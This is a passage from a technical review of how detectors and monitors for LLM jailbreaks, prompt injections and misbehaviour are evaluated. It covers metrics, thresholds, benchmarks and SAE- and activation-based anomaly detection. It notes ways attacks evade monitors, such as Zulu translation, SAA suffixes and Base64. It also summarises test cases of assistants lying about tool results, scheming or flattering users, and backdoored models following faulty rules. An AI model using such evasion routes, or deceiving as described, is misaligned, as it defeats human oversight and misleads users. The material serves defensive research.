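A detector can even do worse than chance on hard negatives. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) also study entropy, but they measure its direction, checking whether it has risen or fallen at each token after the first. Their best-performing score is the share of steps that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. They call these prompts jailbreaks, but the three harmful datasets contain mostly openly harmful requests.

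They first compared the harmful prompts with two sets of benign ones, and then with the benign prompts in JailbreakBench, which deal with sensitive subjects. The mean AUROCs were:

| Model | Two ordinary benign sets | JailbreakBench benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 |

Nikolenko and colleagues describe the fall as a diagnostic result rather than a failure, and attribute it to overlap between the two classes. But complete overlap would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The observed 0.348 means that when a benign prompt is paired with a harmful one, the benign prompt gets the more suspicious score about 65% of the time. The score must therefore reflect some property that these benign prompts have more of than the harmful ones. Length and sentence form are plausible candidates. The researchers acknowledge that length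 affects entropy, but leave a comparison with simple detectors based on length and vocabulary for later work.

Some of the benign labels are debatable. One prompt asks for an email that gets a user to give their login credentials, which a labeler could reasonably call phishing. But wrong labels are unlikely to explain the result, because the AUROC would be about 0.5 even if every benign prompt were really a harmful request of the same kind as the others.

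### Crossing harmfulness with form

A crossed design includes prompts with every combination of two properties, so that their effects can be told apart, whereas hard negatives add only one kind of prompt that ordinary benchmarks lack. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* presents BELLS, a benchmark with a crossed design built by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). BELLS varies how harmful a request is and whether it is plain or disguised by a jailbreak. The 990 plain requests are split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and the researchers made more than 5,000 disguised versions of them.

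The following flag rates, which are invented, show what a crossed design adds:

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2% | 10% |
| In a jailbreak template | 90% | 95% |

On a benchmark with only plain harmless requests and harmful jailbreaks, the detector would catch 95% of attacks with 2% false alarms. Adding plain harmful requests and harmless requests in a jailbreak template shows that it responds mainly to the template and hardly to harm. The template raises the flag rate by 88 points for harmless requests and 85 for harmful ones, an average of 86.5. Harmful content raises it by only 8 points for plain requests and 5 for those in a template, an average of 6.5.

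CeSIA found this pattern in several commercial products. The products flagged requests written in jailbreak templates, even when the request was for a hot chocolate recipe, but often missed plainly worded harmful requests. Two products caught none of the plain requests in some of the most dangerous categories. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) concludes that general-purpose language models consistently outperformed the five specialized products, even though the models were given only a one-sentence instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. It also concludes that none of the five products was good enough for high-stakes use. The tests date from early 2025, so the ranking may not hold for current products.

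An operator might not mind the false alarms on questions about hot chocolate, since few people put harmless questions in jailbreak templates. If the model already refuses plain harmful requests, a detector that recognizes templates may be enough. But some harmless prompts, especially from people writing fiction, resemble jailbreaks. A detector that recognizes templates is also likely to miss a disguise it hasn't seen. One product did well on jailbreaks written as stories but caught none of the requests written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

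BELLS gives no weight to harmless requests in jailbreak templates when it ranks detectors. Half of its overall score depends on false alarms on plain harmless requests, a quarter on catching plain harmful requests, and a quarter on catching harmful requests in jailbreak templates. CeSIA left out harmless requests in templates because the template makes even a harmless request ambiguous. As a result, a detector that flags every template gets the same overall score as one that judges the request inside it, if they do equally well on the three kinds of prompt that count.

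A successor, *BELLS-O* (2026), covers 33 systems from 17 developers. It measures delay and cost as well as detection and false alarms, so a general-purpose model can't win just by being larger and slower. For content moderation, it repeats the evaluation five times and reports a 95% interval with every rate.

### Predicting whether an attack will succeed

Besides changing the prompts, a benchmark can bring scores down from the ceiling by changing what detectors must predict. Qin and colleagues, whose probe scored 1.000 at detecting whether an injection was present, also tried to predict whether the model would obey it. A model may ignore an injected instruction and finish the user's task correctly, and a detector that blocks every injection would then deprive the user of that answer for no benefit.

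They therefore divide attacks into those the model resists and those that succeed, and measure two kinds of error. One is the share of resisted attacks that the system blocks. The other is the share of all attacks that succeed and get through. Suppose there are 100 injections and the model would obey 20 of them:

| Policy | Resisted attacks blocked | Successful attacks let through |
|---|---|---|
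| Block every injection | 80/80 = 100% | 0/100 = 0% |
| Block nothing | 0/80 = 0% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Block 18 of the 20 successful attacks and 8 of the others | 8/80 = 10% | 2/100 = 2% |

Detectors that identify injections perfectly will tie on a test of whether an injection is present, but they can differ on the harder question of whether the model will obey it. Qin and colleagues train a second probe on the same attention features, using examples labeled by whether the model obeyed, and block a prompt only if both probes flag it. In tests on four tasks and six models, this greatly reduced unnecessary blocking while detection of injections stayed nearly perfect. The reduction was largest when the developer's own instructions were already good at resisting attacks.

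That last result points to a possible shortcut. If a model resists 98% of injections under one set of instructions and 40% under another, a probe could predict success fairly well just by recognizing the instructions. Comparing attacks under the same instructions would show whether the probe can do more than that. The labels also apply to only one model, so researchers have to collect them again when the model changes. A security team may also want to know about failed attacks, in which case flagging one isn't an error, even if blocking the model's answer would be.

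### Failures left out of training

A commercial safety classifier is hard to test on unfamiliar failures because its developer may have trained it on most of the known ones. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own classifiers on 85,164 conversations that deliberately exclude certain failures, then testing them on seven sets of conversations that contain those failures. One set contains jailbreaks. In the others, an assistant lies about tools that failed or don't exist, hides its use of tools, writes insecure code, schemes, flatters the user to an extreme degree or tries to control them. Most of the benchmark therefore concerns the assistant's behavior rather than the user's prompts.

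In one example, every function call in the training data succeeds and every conversation is safe. In the test, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The classifier has learned to treat function calls as safe and misses the lie, while an OOD detector flags the unfamiliar error. To check that the failures were absent from training, the researchers had a language model look for them in a sample of the training conversations. It usually reported them in less than 1% of the sample, and most of those reports were mistakes.

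The classifier alone caught an average of 39% of the failures when few false alarms were allowed on familiar safe conversations. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised this to 45%. Feng and colleagues gained 4 to 7 percentage points from the combinations of these detectors they tried, more than from a classifier 20 times as large.

The comparison somewhat favors the OOD detectors because it counts false alarms only on familiar conversations. The benchmark's harmless Swahili conversations test for false alarms on unfamiliar ones, but they are all unusual in the same way. An operator would also need to know how often the combination flags other kinds of unusual but harmless conversations, such as one in which a tool returns an error.

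### When a test is too hard or too artificial

Researchers can go too far and build a test that no longer resembles the way people use the model. *PIDS-Bench* shows how misleading artificial prompts can be. The researchers added 419 hard negatives that they had written to the training data and retrained two of the detectors:

| Detector | FPR on written hard negatives | FPR on public hard negatives |
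|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

Results on the public prompts show that the detectors had mostly learned to recognize the style of the prompts the researchers wrote. If the benchmark had contained only the researchers' prompts, the extra training would have seemed to solve the problem. Adding more training examples of the same kind didn't help, since the rate on public prompts did not fall steadily as the number rose from 100 to 419. The researchers did not test whether training on prompts more like the public ones would work better.

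Nor is a false-positive rate on hard negatives an estimate of the rate in use. An operator has to weight it by how common such prompts are. If 1% of an operator's benign prompts resemble the public hard negatives and the rest resemble the ordinary ones, the original DeBERTa detector's overall rate is

0.99 × 1.24% + 0.01 × 31.4% ≈ 1.5%

For a company that sells security software, the share might be 20%, and the overall rate would be about 7.3%. The hard negatives matter much more to this company than to the first operator. Neither operator can predict how a detector will perform against determined attackers by weighting detection rates in a similar way, because scores on fixed prompts do not bound performance against attackers who adapt to the detector.

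Matching can also be taken too far. Alshaalan and Rodrigues built some versions of their benchmark in which benign prompts have systematically higher perplexity than attacks, so a detector that flags high perplexity is bound to do badly. These versions are relevant to a service that gets a lot of garbled or foreign-language text, but perplexity may be useful to an operator whose users write ordinary English and whose attackers still use gibberish.

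Choosing hard negatives by running a detector and keeping the prompts it wrongly flags creates a similar problem. That detector will have a false-positive rate of 100% on the resulting set, and another detector that errs on different prompts will look better even if it makes as many mistakes overall. *PIDS-Bench* avoided this by choosing the public prompts for their subject, without looking at which ones the detectors flagged.

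## Detection rates when few false alarms are allowed

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, and 1,000 of them are attacks. A detector with a TPR of 90% catches 900 attacks. At an FPR of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign prompts, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. At an FPR of 0.1% with the same TPR, it raises 999 false alarms, and nearly half of its flags are correct.

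Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If π is the share of prompts that are attacks, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Catching more attacks hardly raises precision when attacks are this rare. At an FPR of 1%, increasing the TPR from 90% to 100% raises precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

Test sets hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that examine the record of an AI agent's actions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct. That figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the share of hard negatives among the harmless sessions.

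Detectors near the ceiling have the same problem. The DeBERTa detector in *PIDS-Bench* had an AUROC of 0.998, but its precision falls from 89.3% if one prompt in ten is an attack to 7.0% if one in a thousand is.

How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what the system does with flagged prompts. If it blocks them, it refuses 9,990 harmless requests. If it sends them to a slower, more accurate check, the operator pays for 9,990 extra checks. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, doubt that any company would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use.

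### Setting the threshold

To get a false positive rate (FPR) of α, an operator scores a sample of benign prompts and sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores. With 1,000 benign prompts and a limit of 1%, the threshold is a score that only ten of them exceed. This calibration needs no attack prompts, but it depends on the few highest benign scores. With 200 prompts and the same limit, only two exceed the threshold, so a different sample could easily move it.

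The threshold's numerical value means little by itself, even when a detector presents its scores as probabilities. Jacob and colleagues tested PromptGuard on their own benchmark of prompt injections:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

A detector may need a new threshold each time it is retrained. In *PIDS-Bench*, the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs of the same DeBERTa detector. The detectors performed about equally well at their own thresholds, but an operator who retrained one and kept the old threshold could get a very different FPR.

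Researchers often choose the threshold on the same benign prompts they use for testing, which guarantees the target FPR, but an operator has to choose it in advance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* acknowledges that choosing its thresholds this way favors the detectors, and Jacob and colleagues write that in retrospect they should have used separate validation data.

### When the threshold meets other traffic

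Separate validation data is not enough if it differs from the operator's traffic. *Beyond AUROC* measures how much this matters for five detectors on four open chat models from 2023 and 2024. Four of the detectors use the model's internals:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 stored benign and malicious prompts.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how small changes to the model's parameters would affect its output, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
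- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations of several layers.
- A linear probe learns its weights from the prompts that MTK stores.

The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, uses only the text.

The researchers first set every threshold to an FPR of 5% on 200 curated instructions from Dolly. They then measured the FPR on 500 benign prompts from real users in ToxicChat:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
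|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could plausibly raise the FPR to about 9%, but most of these figures are higher. Sample size doesn't explain the excess, since MTK had a lower FPR when the researchers set its threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat.

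MTK and the probe exceeded their false-alarm limits partly because their benign reference data also includes Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts resemble this data and get low scores, so a threshold set on them is too low for other prompts. Perplexity uses no reference data and also exceeded its limit, so another cause is probably that curated instructions are tidier than what people type into a chatbot. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, another collection of real conversations, than from Dolly to either.

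A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better than it is. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve attack families. Resetting the threshold on ToxicChat prompts lowered the FPR to 5.4% and the average TPR to 57.0%.

The mismatch can be much smaller. Jacob and colleagues set their own detector's threshold to give an FPR of 1% on prompts from applications, such as a text to summarize with instructions attached. On ordinary chatbot conversations, its FPR was 1.6%. A version trained without conversations had an FPR of 2.2%.

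A fixed threshold can also turn out too high. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds to give an FPR of 1% on standalone prompts, then applied them to emails and tables, some with an injection at the end. One set of injections, which he calls "hijack", consisted of instructions to do things such as translate the answer or write it in code.

| Detector | FPR on harmless documents | Hijack injections missed | AUROC |
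|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 0.424 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 14.5% | 69.3% | 0.625 |
| Language model as judge | 0.1% | 80.5% | 0.909 |

The first two detectors raise many false alarms and still miss most of the attacks. The third, a general-purpose language model instructed to look for injections, ranks attacks fairly well but gives nearly all documents low scores. Biswas calls this purely a calibration failure. A lower threshold would catch more attacks, but an AUROC of 0.909 doesn't determine how many it would catch at an FPR of 1% on documents.

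Biswas's main claim is that these detectors score the attacks they miss as almost certainly harmless. For the two classifiers, this follows largely from the thresholds, which were 0.028 and 0.004. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so its predicted attack probability was less than 3%.

### Attack families that disappear below the threshold

*Beyond AUROC* also reports each attack family separately. The twelve families include requests translated into Zulu, jailbreaks collected from the internet, and requests that another language model kept rewriting until they worked. With thresholds reset on real users' prompts, MTK's results on Llama-2 included:

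| Attack family | AUROC | TPR at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| SAA (template with a searched suffix) | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| PAIR (rewritten by a language model) | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| Zulu (translated requests) | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| JailJudge (mixed jailbreaks) | 0.895 | 54.8% |

MTK has a higher AUROC on SAA than on JailJudge, but the share of SAA prompts it catches is only about a fifth of the share for JailJudge. If the scores followed two normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.942 would correspond to a TPR of about 73% at this FPR.

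A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing at a low FPR. Suppose every prompt in a family gets the same score, and 5.8% of benign prompts score higher. The AUROC is 0.942, but the detector catches none of the family at any FPR below 5.8% and all of it just above that. The SAA prompts come close to this case because they all contain the same request and differ mainly in their suffixes. MTK's detection rate on SAA rose from 11.4% at an FPR of 5.4% to 100% at an FPR of 7.6%. Among 500 benign prompts, that is a difference of eleven false alarms, so the exact TPR for this family depends a good deal on which benign prompts were sampled.

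To check whether the result depended on using only one request, the researchers put 850 different harmful requests into the SAA format. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffix, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%. The suffix therefore kept MTK from flagging most of the requests, although nobody had designed it to evade MTK.

Such gaps are common among the four detectors that use internals. In 11 of the 16 pairings of detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20% at the 5% limit. Without SAA, the count falls only to 9, and the Zulu prompts account for 8 of those. An operator who saw only the average over families would not know that translating a request into Zulu was often enough to get past the detector.

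### Reference data and random seeds

MTK's results also depend on which prompts it stores for comparison. At each layer, it sorts the stored prompts by their distance from the new one and finds the k nearest benign prompts. If mⱼ malicious prompts are closer than the j-th nearest benign one, then that benign prompt is in position j + mⱼ. MTK averages these positions:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k)/k

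For example, suppose the nearest stored prompts are, in order, benign, malicious, benign, malicious, malicious and benign. With k = 3, the benign prompts are in positions 1, 3 and 6, so r is 10/3. MTK calculates r at every layer and flags a prompt if its sequence of values is unusual for a benign prompt. The values can be unusual even if the prompt isn't close to malicious prompts. On three of the models, SAA prompts had fewer malicious neighbors ahead of the benign ones than ordinary benign prompts did.

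The researchers repeated the evaluation with about 50 random seeds, which determine the stored prompts, the sample of attacks and part of the scoring. MTK's average AUROC changed relatively little, but its detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, even when they changed only the stored prompts. In every run, MTK caught less than 20% of at least one family with 50 or more prompts. The seeds in MTK's public release gave the highest average AUROC of all the runs on three models and the second highest on the fourth.

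To test the effect of the stored prompts more directly, the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They replaced 200 of MTK's 800 stored malicious prompts with new ones in the SAA format, then reset the threshold to meet a 5% limit on false alarms. The table gives averages over three sets of stored prompts.

| Model | SAA caught, before → after | Other eleven families caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
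| Llama-2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |

Replacing the same 200 prompts with ordinary malicious ones didn't raise detection of SAA on any model, so the format made the difference. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the detector got better at detecting one family and worse at detecting some of the others. On Mistral, it got worse at detecting every family. The smaller loss on Llama-2 may be unrelated to SAA, since the ordinary replacements lowered detection of the other families by about as much.

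This makes it hard to give a single detection rate for MTK as a method. An operator who adds examples of the latest attack to MTK's stored prompts should measure the detection rate for every attack family again, because the average AUROC may hardly change even if the detector stops catching an attack it used to catch.

### How the order of detectors changes

*Beyond AUROC* tested all five detectors at limits of 5% and 1%, with thresholds set on real users' prompts. The stricter limit reduced detection sharply. The two figures mentioned in the first section, a best average AUROC of 0.962 and a best average TPR of 41.6% at the 1% limit, came from different detectors on Llama-3, MTK and the linear probe. Comparing the two on all four models gives:

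| Model | AUROC, MTK / probe | TPR at 5%, MTK / probe | TPR at 1%, MTK / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 / 0.950 | 57.0% / 70.5% | 12.5% / 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 / 0.938 | 74.2% / 68.3% | 17.4% / 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.943 / 0.881 | 60.8% / 50.6% | 16.0% / 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 / 0.889 | 55.4% / 40.3% | 36.9% / 18.8% |

On Llama-3 and Mistral, MTK leads by AUROC and at the 5% false-alarm limit, but the probe catches more attacks at the 1% limit. MTK leads on every measure on Vicuna, and the probe leads on every measure on Llama-2. For a service that must meet the 1% limit, choosing by AUROC would therefore select the worse detector on Llama-3 and Mistral.

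The researchers warn that their table of results is not a ranking of detectors. They had to adapt GradSafe for three of the models and HiddenDetect for all four, and the original developers might have got better results. In the comparison with the probe, MTK used the favorable seeds from its release. Its lead on Vicuna at the 1% limit came with an actual FPR of 2.0% (ten false alarms on 500 benign prompts), compared with 1.2% (six) for the probe. Each average also gives a family with 19 prompts as much weight as one with 500.

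With false alarms limited to 1%, windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, where no other detector caught more than 0.2%. On Vicuna it caught 25.2%. SAA suffixes are strings of improbable text, which raise perplexity. The detector's average AUROC was close to chance, between 0.521 and 0.595. Perfect detection of one family out of twelve adds 8.3 points to the average detection rate, enough to put perplexity ahead of MTK on Llama-2, at 17.1% against 12.5%. An average over families can therefore hide a detector that works well on only one family but is worth adding to another detector.

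AUROC and detection rates also disagree about products. Jacob and colleagues compared five existing injection detectors on about 24,000 prompts. By AUROC, PromptGuard was the best of them and well ahead of InjecGuard, a classifier trained to reduce false alarms:

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
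| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

InjecGuard detects more attacks than PromptGuard at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, fewer at 0.1%, and more again at 0.05%. Which one looks better to a buyer therefore depends on the FPR used to compare them. Neither is good enough to rely on at any of these three rates.

Jacob and colleagues' own detector, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.998. It caught 94.8% of attacks at an FPR of 1% and 65.3% at an FPR of 0.1%. When they trained the same model on 1,000 examples instead of 20,000, its AUROC fell to 0.981 and its TPR at an FPR of 1% fell to 62.0%. A difference of 0.017 in AUROC, which looks like noise near the ceiling, came with a drop of nearly 33 percentage points in detection.

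### Log-space AUROC

The TPR at a single low FPR can depend on a handful of benign prompts. Ordinary AUROC gives little weight to low FPRs, so a detector could catch nothing at FPRs below 1% and lose at most 0.01 of AUROC. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports AUROC and the TPR at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%. Together these show more of a detector's performance, but they don't provide a single number for comparing detectors.

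Another option is partial AUROC, the area under the curve up to some maximum FPR. *PIDS-Bench* uses a maximum of 10% and finds that DistilBERT beats DeBERTa by 0.937 to 0.850, although DeBERTa is slightly ahead by ordinary measures. But it also reports that DeBERTa caught 98.4% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, compared with 96.3% for DistilBERT. A detector's catch rate can't fall as the allowed FPR rises, so DeBERTa's partial area must be at least 0.9 × 0.984 = 0.886 of the maximum, which is more than the reported 0.850. The two results can't both come from the same prompts, and the reversal should be given little weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

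Researchers at Anthropic use log-space AUROC. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, plot TPR against the logarithm of FPR, between 0.1% and 10%, and measure the area under that curve. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses the same measure for very strong classifiers and scales it to run from 0 to 1. With u for the base-10 logarithm of FPR, this gives

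log-space AUROC = ½ × ∫ TPR(10ᵘ) du, from u = −3 to u = −1

FPRs from 0.1% to 1% make up half of the range, and FPRs from 1% to 10% make up the other half. A detector that caught 40% of attacks throughout the first half and 90% throughout the second would score 0.65.

Log-space AUROC separates the two imaginary detectors from earlier, which both had an AUROC of 0.98. One catches nothing until the FPR reaches 2% and everything after that, so its log-space AUROC is (log 0.1 − log 0.02)/2, or about 0.35. The other catches 98% throughout and scores 0.98.

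A detector that guesses at random has a TPR equal to its FPR, which gives it a log-space AUROC of about 0.02 instead of the usual 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer the measure because it covers the low FPRs that matter in use and is less noisy than the TPR at a single FPR. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) adopts the same range for the same reasons. The measure still needs many benign prompts. At an FPR of 0.1%, a test with 1,000 benign prompts allows one false alarm, and a test with 500, as in *Beyond AUROC*, allows none.

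The FPR also depends on the choice of benign prompts. Cunningham and colleagues' harmless test data includes OR-Bench, which has many harmless prompts that sound harmful, so they expect higher FPRs than on typical traffic. An FPR of 1% on such data could correspond to a much lower rate in use. Log-space AUROC is still an average over different FPRs, so an operator with a fixed FPR limit also needs the TPR at that limit.

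### What AUROC is still good for

AUROC helps explain why a detection rate is low. At the 5% false-alarm limit, HiddenDetect on Llama-3 and MTK on Llama-2 both missed most SAA prompts. HiddenDetect's AUROC on these prompts was 0.090, far below chance. No threshold can fix that, so the operator needs a different detector or different reference data. MTK's AUROC was 0.942, and a slightly looser limit was enough to catch all the prompts. The operator then has to decide whether the extra detections are worth the extra false alarms.

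AUROC is easier to compare across tests than precision or F1 because it doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks. If a researcher randomly removes half of the attacks from a test set, the same detector's precision and F1 fall, while its AUROC stays about the same.

Finally, AUROC makes better use of small samples. With 100 benign prompts, an FPR of 1% is one false alarm, and the TPR at that limit depends on the one or two benign prompts with the highest scores. AUROC uses every pair of prompts, so a researcher deciding which layer of a model to read can use it to rule out poor choices. Choosing among the good layers takes more benign prompts, preferably from the traffic that the detector will screen.

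## What comparisons of complex and simple detectors have found

MTK's lead over a linear probe varied with the model and the false-alarm limit. Researchers have also compared simple detectors with ones that analyze individual parts of a model, sort prompts into groups, or follow a prompt token by token. A gain over the baseline is most informative when the baseline had room to improve and both detectors were trained on the same data.

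### Looking for unusual behavior inside a model

The research group EleutherAI studied mechanistic anomaly detection, the task of flagging unusual internal behavior without knowing in advance what form it will take. It tested detectors on the Alice-and-Bob models from Johnston and colleagues, which follow a faulty rule when a prompt contains a Bob-like name. The researchers fitted each detector on easy questions with Alice-like names, then checked whether it could pick out Bob-like prompts among hard questions. The baseline was Mahalanobis distance on activations.

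The most elaborate alternative describes a prompt by how much each attention head affects the model's answer. A technique called attribution patching estimates how much the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if a head's output were replaced with its average output. An outlier score can treat the resulting list of effects like any other vector. The researchers reasoned that when Alice and Bob would answer differently, some internal change should be able to switch the model from one answer to the other. A variant estimates how much such changes would alter the output of a probe trained to predict the model's answer.

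They also tried a normalizing flow, a trained, reversible function that reshapes activations into a simple distribution. For several kinds of input, they replaced Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor, which compares how thinly the stored examples are spread around a prompt with how thinly they are spread around its neighbors. The AUROCs, averaged over tasks, include:

| Input | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
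|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects of heads | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Effects of heads | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Effects on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |

On Mistral, the best alternative beats the baseline by 0.036. But EleutherAI's earlier post reports an average of 0.871 for the baseline on the same model, which would beat every alternative in the table, so the apparent gain is smaller than the difference between the two reports of the baseline. On Llama, only the local outlier factor, applied to the same activations, beats the baseline, and it is hardly more complex.

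The baseline left room for improvement on some tasks, but not all. With Llama, the best detector scored 1.000, the highest possible score, on all five arithmetic tasks. On questions about whether a city's population exceeds some number, the average detector scored 0.494 and the best 0.581, even though the model had learned Bob's faulty rule.

In a later post, EleutherAI explains most of this variation by the distance between the centers of the two classes:

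S = ‖μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)‖² / total variance

The total variance is the sum of the variances of the activation vector's entries. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

An idealized case suggests why. Suppose the activation has 4,096 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1. If S is 0.01, the squared distance between the centers is about 41, so they are 6.4 standard deviations apart. A linear probe that measured along the direction from one center to the other would have an AUROC of almost exactly 1. Mahalanobis distance doesn't use that direction. It adds up the squared deviations in all 4,096 numbers. This sum averages 4,096 for Alice's prompts, with a standard deviation of about 90, and only 41 more for Bob's, so the AUROC is about 0.625. If S is 0.1, Bob's average is 410 higher than Alice's and the AUROC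 is 0.999.

Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, so these exact figures won't apply to them. But the calculation shows how a difference that is easy to find with labels can be almost undetectable without them. A more elaborate outlier score has the same problem. An operator also can't calculate S in advance, because that takes labeled examples of the misbehavior.

Extra data improved detection more than extra structure did. The quantum entropy score compares unlabeled test prompts with Alice's easy prompts to find the direction in which the test prompts vary more. If the test data includes Bob's prompts, the gap between the centers of Alice's and Bob's prompts adds variance in the direction that Mahalanobis distance can't identify. Quantum entropy's average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. An operator using such a score has to collect some of the suspicious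 traffic before flagging any of it.

The attribution-based detectors picked up something different. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of one such detector had a correlation of only 0.60 with the baseline's, compared with 0.97 for the local outlier factor on activations. In the first post, attribution did notably better than activations on a task about logical inference. But combining the two didn't help. Joining their vectors gave an average of 0.850 and averaging their scores gave 0.843, both below the 0.871 for activations alone. EleutherAI has since given the work lower priority.

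### Sparse autoencoder features

An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack. They could still make that information easier to use. For example, if one feature represents weapons, a probe trained on few examples can put weight on that feature instead of learning how to combine thousands of activation values.

EleutherAI tested a detector that used SAE features without labels, counting the features that a prompt activated but no trusted prompt had. Its average AUROC on Llama was 0.737, compared with 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on activations. The two methods' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the detectors seem to have drawn nearly the same distinctions.

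Labeled data hasn't produced a consistent gain either. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE features with raw activations as inputs to supervised probes on 113 tasks. According to Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, the SAE probes rarely did better. They mention exceptions under difficult conditions, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data. Google DeepMind also reported negative results in 2025, including for probes that detect harmful intent.

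Fomin's benchmark provides a comparison well below the ceiling. With whole datasets left out of training, a probe had an AUROC of 0.912 on raw activations but only 0.838 on SAE features. A prompt's dataset could also be identified more accurately from SAE features than from raw activations, so one possible reason for the lower score is that SAE features made it easier for the probe to learn the shortcut of recognizing the dataset.

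### Local sparsity

Chen and colleagues observe that similar inputs tend to activate many of the same SAE features, so a detector may need to monitor only a small fraction of the 16,384 features. They collected about 206,000 safe examples per model and fitted their detectors on 80% of them, using no unsafe examples.

The detectors read the activation at the last token of the model's response, so they act after the model has written its answer. The unsafe test examples come from collections of harmful requests, hateful language and HarmBench attacks. Attacks that the model refused count as safe. The results therefore apply to unsafe exchanges and may not hold for detectors that screen prompts.

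The simpler of the two methods, FreqMask-KM, sorts the safe examples into 50 to 200 groups and keeps the features that are most often active in the safe data as a whole. It finds the group whose center is nearest to a new example, then adds up the differences from that center over the kept features:

score(x) = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|, summed over the kept features j

Here zⱼ is the strength of feature j in the new example, and μⱼ is its average in the group. Suppose there are three features, the group's center is (2, 0, 1), and the method keeps the first and third. An example at (5, 7, 1) scores |5 − 2| + |1 − 1| = 3. The method ignores the second feature's increase from 0 to 7. EleutherAI's count relied on the kind of feature that this method discards.

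The second method, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate set of features for each group. On most models it also slightly adjusts the SAE for each group so that a few features can accurately reconstruct the group's activations. An example's score is the error in reconstructing its activation.

The baselines include Mahalanobis distance and a Gaussian mixture, which describes the safe data as several bell curves instead of one. A linear probe trained on unsafe examples as well provides a reference. The AUROCs, averaged over the three kinds of unsafe data, were:

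| Model | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.972 |
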